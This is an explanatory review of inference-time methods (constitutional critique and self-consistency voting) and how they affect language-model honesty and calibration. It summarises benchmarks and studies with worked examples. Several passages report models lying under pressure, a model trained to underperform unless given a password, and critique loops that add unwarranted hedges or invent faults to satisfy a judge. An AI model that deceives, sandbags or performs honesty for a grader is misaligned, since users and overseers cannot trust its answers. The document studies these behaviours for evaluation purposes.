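# Constitutional critique and self-consistency at inference time: effects on honesty and calibration, cost, and dependence on the scaffold

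## Honesty, calibration and the two methods: the terms needed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. They then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions. These assistants get facts wrong. Under some instructions, they also give answers that contradict the ones they give when asked plainly, and many express far more certainty than their accuracy justifies.

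Developers can address these faults with more training, or they can leave the weights unchanged and change how they use the trained model. Inference is the running of a trained model, and an inference-time method changes the model's output at that stage, by prompting or sampling. Two families of these methods are relevant to honesty and to calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. In constitutional critique, the model uses a constitution, a list of principles in plain language, to check and rewrite its answer. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and a program returns the most common final answer. The scaffold is everything a developer puts around the model to improve its answer: added instructions, critique steps, repeated samples and the rule that combines them.

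### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869; digging began in 1859. The invented replies below show what each procedure does.

Without a scaffold, the model runs once and produces a single sample. It replies, incorrectly and without expressing any doubt, that the canal opened in 1867.

Now a developer adds a constitution with the principle that answers should not sound more certain than the model's knowledge allows. The model writes the same first answer, then criticizes it for giving an exact year without any sign of doubt. It revises the answer to say that the canal opened in the late 1860s, probably 1869, and that the user should check the date. This revision both corrects the year and expresses doubt, but the model could just as easily have kept 1867 and put "I believe" in front of it.

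For the vote, the developer drops the constitution and has the model answer ten times from scratch. Seven answers are 1869, two are 1867 and one is 1859, so the program returns 1869. The agreement rate, the share of samples that match the most common answer, is 0.7. The user sees that number only if the developer chooses to show it.

Critique can change both the content of an answer and the confidence it expresses, while a vote only selects among answers the model already gives. If seven of the ten samples had been 1867, the program would have returned 1867 with the same agreement rate of 0.7.

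### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. For an answer of three tokens $a_1, a_2, a_3$ to a prompt $q$, that is

$$P(a_1, a_2, a_3 \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q)\, P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\, P(a_3 \mid q, a_1, a_2)$$

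and a longer answer adds one factor for each further token. Always picking the likeliest token is greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer every time, at least in principle. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can part ways at any step and end in different years for the canal.

Temperature sets how adventurous the draw is. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $\tau$ the temperature, then

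$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, those become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. Near zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so ten votes would all be for the same answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the voting method, sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.

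They also had the model write out its reasoning before the answer, a technique called chain of thought. For example, when asked how many cars are in a car park that held three before two more arrived, the model writes that there were three, that two came, and that three plus two is five, then answers. This suits voting well because ten samples can reason in different ways and still reach the same number.

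The simplest scaffold is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the deployer places ahead of the user's message. The deployer can put a constitution there without adding a critique step. According to *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many deployers set their principles this way, and for many closed commercial models it may be the only method they have. This makes it the natural baseline for testing whether the extra steps of critique and revision improve on telling the model the principles at the start.

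### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

People use "honest" loosely for a model that gets things right. The looseness does real damage here, since a scaffold that makes a model more accurate can then pass for one that makes it more honest. Honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, whatever the model believes. The canal question can go wrong, or half wrong, in three ways:

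- An honest mistake. The model gives 1867 however anyone words the question, and it tells the user 1867.
- A lie. The model gives 1869 to every neutral question. A system prompt then casts it as a copywriter for a tour firm whose brochures say 1859, and it tells a customer 1859.
- A correct answer with too much confidence. The model says 1869 and adds that it is 99% certain, but of all the dates it gives with 99% certainty only 70% are right.

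A false reply alone doesn't show whether the model lied or made a mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing how the model answers without pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured the model to assert something false in each of 1,500 examples and recorded its statement $S$. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, added two indirect questions if the fact was yes-or-no, and took consistent replies as the model's belief $B$. The model lies when $S \neq B$ and it intends the listener to accept $S$. The scenarios build in this intent, and the benchmark doesn't measure it separately. Accuracy compares $B$ with the truth.

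The test does not depend on whether a language model has beliefs in any richer sense, which is disputed. But it has some weaknesses. If the model's neutral replies disagree with one another, the test treats it as having no belief, so its answer under pressure cannot count as a lie. Evading the question under pressure does not count as a lie either. Because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, a model that evaded every question would score perfectly, so it helps to read the separate count of evasions that Ren and colleagues supply. Their automated labels matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 checked examples, so very small differences between scores deserve some caution.

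*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that does not require intent, in which a lie is any statement that the model believes to be false. To establish belief in one test set, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, answered correctly in a neutral setting and incorrectly once the prompt implied that the user meant harm. The model knew the correct answers, so ignorance cannot explain the wrong ones. This inference is less certain for a model that they had trained to fail at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. That model gets most questions wrong by default, and it may in some sense believe its wrong answers.

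Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The model that claims 99% for the canal is miscalibrated only because of how often its other 99% claims are correct.

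A method can improve accuracy, calibration or honesty without changing the other two. For example, Guo and colleagues took an image classifier whose confidence was off by 16.5 percentage points on average and divided its scores by a temperature fitted on held-out examples. This reduced the gap to 1.3 points without changing any predictions, so accuracy stayed the same. (Temperature here only rescales the reported probability of an answer already chosen; when a language model samples text, temperature affects which answer comes out.) Across 27 language models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models came from several developers, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty to design and fine-tuning choices, but the results still show that neither accuracy nor honesty can be inferred from the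 other. In the canal example, an instruction to be honest might get the lying model to answer 1869, but it cannot correct the honest mistake, because that model has no better date to offer.

### Putting numbers on calibration

Every calibration measure needs a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists several confidence signals: token probabilities, the certainty that the model states in words or numbers (verbalised confidence), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. Repeated sampling adds the agreement rate. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its verbalised confidence is not, or the reverse, and a user ordinarily sees only the text. A claim that a scaffold "improves calibration" is therefore incomplete without the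 name of the signal.

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are correct. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the stated confidence. Accuracy in the second group is 0.6, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

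The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 33 of the 40 less confident answers in the example were correct instead, the ECE with two bins would be 0.18, because the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. With all 100 answers in a single bin, these errors would cancel. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so the ECE would be zero. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable, even for the same models and questions.

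The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) isolates something they don't, which is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This matters a good deal in practice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. Adding the same amount to every confidence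 leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot detect general overconfidence.

The table applies all three measures to the original 100 answers, 69 of them correct, and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on all 100 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on the 60, 0.6 on the 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

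A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.69 has a perfect ECE, but the user can't use that number to decide which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this degenerate case, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for much the same reason. Even the Brier score improves when the model replaces its overconfident but somewhat informative numbers with a flat 0.69. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and this split explains the improvement. In the top row, miscalibration adds 0.0135 to the score, while resolution (the credit for telling stronger groups of answers from weaker ones) subtracts only 0.0054. The flat 0.69 removes both terms, which lowers the score overall. The bottom row avoids the miscalibration and keeps the resolution,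 so it has the best (lowest) score of the three.

A scaffold that encourages caution can lower ECE by making the model hedge every answer to about the same degree, so a lower ECE alone is weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising its errors.

Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The measures are also better suited to tasks with clear right and wrong answers, such as short-answer questions, multiple choice and mathematics. For an essay or a page of advice, it is unclear what "correct" or "the confidence" would refer to.

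### Where the two methods came from

The name "constitutional" can mislead readers about what researchers have tested, because *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) presents the method as a way of training models. In the first stage, a model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticises and revises those replies against the principles. The researchers then fine-tune a model (train it further) on the revised replies. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with an AI model's judgements replacing human labels for harm. The finished assistant answers users directly, without running the critique loop.

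Bai and colleagues also targeted harmlessness. They name honesty among their broader aims, but their worked example asks the model to find content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", not content that is false. Good results for a model trained this way are therefore weak evidence about whether a critique step at inference time makes another model more honest.

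Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the critique and revision loop at inference in *Reflect*, using a whole constitution and no training. In their comparison of earlier work, they classify Constitutional AI as a method that does not run at inference, and list Self-Refine, which did revise answers at inference, as lacking a constitution. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, much the same group then trains the model to critique its answers, while the deployer still supplies the principles at inference.

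Google researchers introduced self-consistency in March 2022 as an inference method that needs no training or second model. Their goal was to improve accuracy on reasoning problems, not honesty. Sampling 40 answers per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using the agreement rate among those answers as a measure of confidence needs its own evidence.

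The term has since gained a wider meaning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" for agreement between a model's answers to related inputs, such as paraphrases or the same question from users with different opinions, and propose it as a training objective. A model can be consistent in one sense but not the other. For example, it might answer 1869 in all ten samples, then switch to 1867 when the user mentions having read that date. Below, self-consistency means the vote over repeated answers to the same prompt.

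## How critique and revision against written principles works

### The original loop

The models in the 2022 work on Constitutional AI are long out of date, but the early findings still matter because later systems kept most parts of the critique-and-revision loop and some of its problems.

Bai and colleagues started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful. One of their prompts asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app for the job. The loop then ran like this:

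1. A program adds a critique request, which tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last reply.
2. The model writes a critique. In the wifi case it notes that hacking a neighbour's network invades their privacy and may break the law.
3. The program adds a revision request, which tells the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.
4. The model writes a revision, which advises against the plan and warns of legal trouble.

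The program then drops the critique and attaches the revision to the original question, so the loop can run again with one question and one answer. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds per prompt. Each of their 16 principles paired a critique request with a revision request, and the program drew one principle at random for each round, so four rounds could cover at most a quarter of the constitution. A larger pool of principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, but Bai and colleagues valued it because it made the revisions more varied, which is useful in training data.

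The researchers scored every version with preference models to see whether extra rounds of revision helped. These models learn from human choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The researchers warn that the scores are less reliable when they are high. They also read the revisions and found that the first usually removed most of the harm and later ones made minor changes.

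One published example, a request for advice on shoplifting, shows what later rounds of critique and revision can look like. The first revision calls stealing unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect. The third says the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth says that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests a child, and the final revision removes the point about legality. A model that must criticise a mostly sound answer may invent a fault and revise the answer to fix it.

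Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it gives people some view of the model's reasoning. Their observations suggest some caution about that view, because their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. If an answer can improve after a mistaken critique, the critique doesn't fully explain the improvement. Much of the improvement may have come from the revision request, which already told the model what to remove.

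The models also sometimes wrote a critique when prompted for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues fixed this with few-shot prompting, which here meant placing example critiques and revisions, all in the same format, before the real task.

### Self-Refine: the loop on live answers

A few months later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a similar loop to improve answers at inference. One model writes the draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. In place of a constitution, the researchers wrote prompts for each task with examples of useful feedback, which names a specific passage and proposes a concrete change. If $x$ is the request, $y_t$ the current version and $f_t$ the feedback on it, one round is

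$$f_t = \mathrm{LM}(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

where LM stands for a call to the language model with the instructions for that step. The second call includes every earlier version and all the feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the option of stopping once quality levels off.

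Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and the gains varied widely. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 74.6% of comparisons and its first draft in 25.4%. The 49.2-point improvement the paper reports is the difference between these two shares. On school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it had no criticism to use in the revision step.

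Gains also shrank with each revision. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, the average score rose from 29.0 for the draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after the first, second and third revisions.

Feedback mattered more in Self-Refine than critique had for the large models in the 2022 work, at least on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a passage to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On making code faster, the scores under the same three conditions were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. The revision prompts may help explain the difference between the two studies, because the 2022 revision request named the faults to remove, while a model in Self-Refine that receives no feedback has much less information about what to change.

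### Reflect's algorithm

*Reflect*, which Bell and colleagues published in January 2026, brings the constitution and the live loop together. It checks each answer against every principle at once, and the same prompts work for any constitution. Let $C$ be the constitution, $x$ the user's message and $\theta$ a threshold that the deployer sets. The procedure has up to three calls to one model:

1. **Draft.** The model receives $C$ and $x$, with an instruction to follow all the principles, and writes an answer $y$.
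2. **Self-rating.** The model receives the constitution, the message and its own answer, and rates the answer's conformity to each principle from 1 to 5. This gives a list of ratings $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
3. **Critique and revision.** If any rating is below $\theta$, the model receives everything so far and writes a critique followed by a new answer. Otherwise the user gets the draft.

In symbols, the user receives

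$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \min_i s_i \geq \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}(C, x, y, s) & \text{if } \min_i s_i < \theta \end{cases}$$

Bell and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ throughout, so a rating of 1 or 2 triggers a revision and a 3 does not. In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The model gives itself 2 for considering all perspectives and 3 for asking clarifying questions. In its revision, the model adds a passage on differing attitudes to gun ownership but doesn't ask where the user lives, even though the answer depends on it.

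The rating step is partly meant to save computation, since an answer that already follows the principles needs no critique. It also spares good answers needless revision, which can introduce new violations. The shoplifting example shows why this concern is reasonable.

This makes the rating the weak point of the procedure. If the model misses a violation, no critique happens and the user gets the flawed draft. Bell and colleagues report that the opposite error, in which the model flags violations that their judge would not, is more common. They argue that models are still better at recognising violations than at avoiding them, probably because a model has the whole answer available when rating it but cannot use the end of an answer while writing the beginning. This plausibly explains how a model could spot a missing expression of doubt, but a wrong date is harder to spot because the evidence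 that it is wrong is not in the text.

The order of the parts in the third call matters for the same reason. The model writes its reasoning, then the critique, then the revision, so the critique can influence the new answer. If the revision came first, the critique could only justify it. Bell and colleagues caution that even in the right order, the written reasoning may misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer.

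### One honesty principle, from draft to revision

In this invented example, a museum's chatbot has a constitution with three principles: say when you are unsure, keep answers short, and suggest a source where one would help. A visitor asks when London's first coffee house opened. The usual date is 1652.

The model drafts its answer with all three principles in the prompt. It writes that the first coffee house opened in St Michael's Alley in 1650. The year is wrong, though the street is right, and the model has not followed the instruction to express doubt.

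In the second call, the model rates this draft 2 for saying when it is unsure, 5 for brevity and 3 for suggesting a source. The lowest rating is below the threshold, so the program requests a critique. If the first rating had been 3, the program would have sent the draft to the visitor.

In its critique, the model writes that the answer gives an exact year for a seventeenth-century event without expressing doubt, and proposes marking the year as approximate. It does not write that 1650 is wrong. It then revises the answer to say that the coffee house opened in St Michael's Alley, probably around 1650, but that the model is not certain of the year.

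The visitor is better off with this version, but the revision alone doesn't show whether the model has become more honest. Suppose two models produce this same final sentence. When asked the question neutrally several times, one answers 1650, 1652 and 1654, while the other answers 1650 every time and says it is sure when asked. The first model has reported a real uncertainty, while the second, as far as anyone can tell, has added a doubt it does not have in order to satisfy a principle.

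### What Reflect changed, and by how much

Bell and colleagues tested Reflect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They drew 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke bad behaviour, SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and wrote a separate constitution for each. They chose unusual principles so that the models would not already have learned to follow them. The twelve principles for SafeRLHF include using gentle humour, including postcolonial critiques and considering consequences seven generations ahead. The ten for HH-RLHF include referring to major events from US history.

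The baseline was Reflect's first draft, written with the constitution in the prompt. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every answer on every principle from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a violation.

| Prompts | Model | Mean score, draft → Reflect | Violations, draft → Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 → 4.65 | 7.7% → 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 → 4.16 | 47.3% → 13.3% |
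| SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B | 4.59 → 4.63 | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 → 4.60 | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 → 4.41 | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 3.96 → 4.18 | 13.8% → 7.7% |

Violations fell in all six cases, and the confidence intervals for the differences all exclude zero. For GPT-4.1-mini on SafeRLHF, the paper's text gives the rise in mean score as less than 0.01, but its results table and statistical test both give 0.098, so the smaller figure is almost certainly a mistake. The mean score barely rose because most answers already scored well, but violations fell by more than half.

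The percentages are shares of individual ratings, and each SafeRLHF answer received twelve ratings. A rate of 7.7% is about 463 violations among 6,000 ratings, so the share of answers that broke at least one principle could be far higher.

Reflect had little effect on accuracy. With the SafeRLHF constitution, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95.1% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 94.7% without a constitution. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. The draft already scored 85.8% before critique, so the small drop appeared when the constitution was added to the prompt, and critique did not change it.

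Bell and colleagues also compared Reflect with Self-Refine. They had to adapt Self-Refine's prompts because its feedback tended to drift from the given principles towards general values such as helpfulness. On SafeRLHF, GPT-4.1-mini had violations in 1.8% of ratings after one cycle of the adapted version and 1.4% after the full loop. They call this comparable to Reflect's 3.5%, which understates Self-Refine's advantage, though Self-Refine also used far more tokens.

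The order reversed on a simpler constitution that asked only for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The violation rate was 0.27% for the draft, 0.20% for Reflect, and 0.60% for the adapted Self-Refine after one cycle, or 0.53% after the full loop. These rates reflect only a handful of ratings that found violations, so they are weak evidence. They are consistent with the concern about unnecessary revision, since the adapted prompts told the model to be strict and to reserve full marks for exceptional answers. The judge found almost nothing wrong with the drafts, so this test left little room for honesty to improve.

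### What the judge measures

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to rate a sample of answers. The judge's verdicts on whether an answer violated a principle matched people's 89% of the time for the HH-RLHF constitution and 81% for SafeRLHF. People agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time, respectively. This is decent support for using the judge to measure conformity, though raw agreement includes agreement by chance.

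This does not support using the judge to measure honesty. The judge receives a question, an answer and a principle, but not the model's answer to the same question in a neutral setting, so it could not tell the two coffee-house models apart.

One principle in the SafeRLHF constitution is close to the invented example, since it requires answers to state degrees of confidence on challenging questions. In a published run, GPT-4.1-mini declined to explain how to hurt people through online trolling, then rated its refusal 2 for stating confidence and 1 for humour. Its revision compared a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives, and described confidence in support networks as "reasonably high". No step in the loop had estimated that confidence, and the model added the statement, like the joke, in response to a low rating.

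Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge probably gives higher scores to answers that explicitly mention each principle. With a principle about uncertainty, such a judge would reward phrases like "I'm not certain" whether or not they correspond to the model's errors. In a separate test, Bell and colleagues used the constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness on 500 provocative prompts. The judge's average honesty score of 4.98 out of 5 shows only that the answers read as honest.

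### Training the loop into the model, and choosing the principles

In *Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues trained five open models to draft, critique and revise within a single generation. The training changes the weights, so this is not strictly an inference-time method. The researchers dropped the ratings from 1 to 5 because they found them inefficient and hard to calibrate in this setting. Instead, the model reasons briefly about which principles it could serve better, then decides whether to keep or revise the draft.

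Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different developer, Anthropic, compared the trained models' answers with the prompted loop's on principles that had not appeared in training. It preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model. Across all the comparisons that 162 recruited people checked, their majority verdicts favoured the trained models 85.3% of the time, against 91.3% for the judge.

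Part of the advantage comes from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while the prompted loop revised between 21% and 99%, depending on the model. Bell and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where both had revised. For Tulu-3-8B, the win rate hardly changed, from 86.9% to 82.9%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, it dropped from 84.5% to 58.6%, which is not clearly better than chance on just 70 cases. Bell and colleagues conclude that the trained models reason more effectively as well as more often, but this holds better for some models than for others.

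Another approach applies the constitution while the model is still writing. Bell and colleagues mention Principle-Guided Decoding, a 2025 method that steers token choice towards the principles without a separate critique of the finished answer.

All of these systems take the constitution as given. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to turn people's stated values, and their reasons for preferring one reply over another, into a list of ten principles. For their own use, 41 of 51 participants preferred this list to one that an earlier method had inferred from the preferences alone, and factuality was the most common reason.

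The researchers then trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each list, using critique and revision to produce training data, as in 2022. They read 100 replies to provocative prompts from each copy and found misinformation in 7% of those from the copy trained on the older list and in none of those from the other. On MMLU, the two copies scored 62.1% and 62.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

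## Whether critique and honesty prompts make models more honest

A critique step gives the model no new facts. The same weights produce the draft, the criticism and the revision, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. The draft may have withheld what the model knew, as with the copywriter in the Suez Canal example, or the answer may be easier to check than to find. Most people can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391 more easily than they can factor 391, and a model may likewise notice a mistake in review that it made while writing.

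Neither possibility helps with an honest mistake, which the model will probably approve on review, because the critic shares the writer's errors. A poor critic can also spoil good answers. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is correct, and revision corrects a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

A model that is right half the time gains accuracy from critique as long as $r$ is larger than $d$. At 95% accuracy, $r$ has to be more than 19 times $d$, which is one reason to expect critique to help stronger models less.

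### The dispute over self-correction

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from having models check their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that the gains came from how the experiments were designed. Some earlier researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop the loop, so the model never revised a correct answer and $d$ was zero by design. On a multiple-choice test, continuing the loop also reveals that the first choice was wrong, so even a blind guess among the remaining options will raise the score.

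Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With answer key |
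|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The loop helped whenever it had the answer key, and only then. It is less clear how much harm it did without the key. On 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by almost 38 points after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request to find problems pushed the model towards other plausible-looking options. On GSM8K, it kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes spoiled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. GPT-4-Turbo, given a milder prompt to verify its answer and explain, fell from 91.5%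 to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds. Each drop is one question in 200, so the safer conclusion is that review had no effect on that model.

Review does correct some wrong answers. In one problem, a host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice. After review it reached the right total of $24, but its critique wrongly attributed the error to the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem supplies.

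Review also takes extra calls to the model, so Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer, read one another's answers and answer again, with a simple vote over the same number of answers. One answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. With six answers, debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%; with nine, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. They didn't include the single-model critique loop in this test, so only a rough comparison is possible. A vote over three answers scored 82.5%, while a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one review, which also takes three calls.

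Some of the gains also came from giving the model clearer instructions for revision than for the first draft. In the Self-Refine task of writing a text with 20 to 30 given words, the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts with a newer GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the draft alone reached 81.8%, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%. The Reflect experiments avoided this problem because the model had the constitution before it wrote the draft.

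These results cover only reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that critique may improve style or safety, because a model can often detect an inappropriate reply even when it cannot find a flaw in its own reasoning. That is consistent with Reflect's better conformity scores, but those scores don't measure honesty.

### When a second look helps, and models that reason first

By June 2024, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) had claimed the opposite. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of task review works on, testing five newer models with one round of review and no outside feedback.

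The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Review changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. On a harder reasoning test, gains were also larger for subtasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although Stav and colleagues relied on other language models to judge how easy each subtask was to check.

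The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are more relevant to factual honesty. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice part, but it abandoned right answers worth 8.5 of its original 11 points and gained 11 points on other questions. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% and also abandoned right answers worth 8.5 points. When most first choices are wrong, a model that discarded its first choice and picked another at random would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the models recognised their errors.

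The study used a single first answer as its baseline and did not test a vote with the same amount of compute, so Huang and colleagues' objection on that point still applies. Claude Haiku 4.5 also revised too much in a word-association game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and that reasoning already includes checking and backtracking, so an outside review has less to add. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini Pro models gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points on the reasoning and expert questions. *RefineBench* (2025) reports a similar limit for DeepSeek-R1, which did most of its self-checking in the first turn and much less in later ones. When asked to refine its work again, it tended to fix only what it had fixed before.

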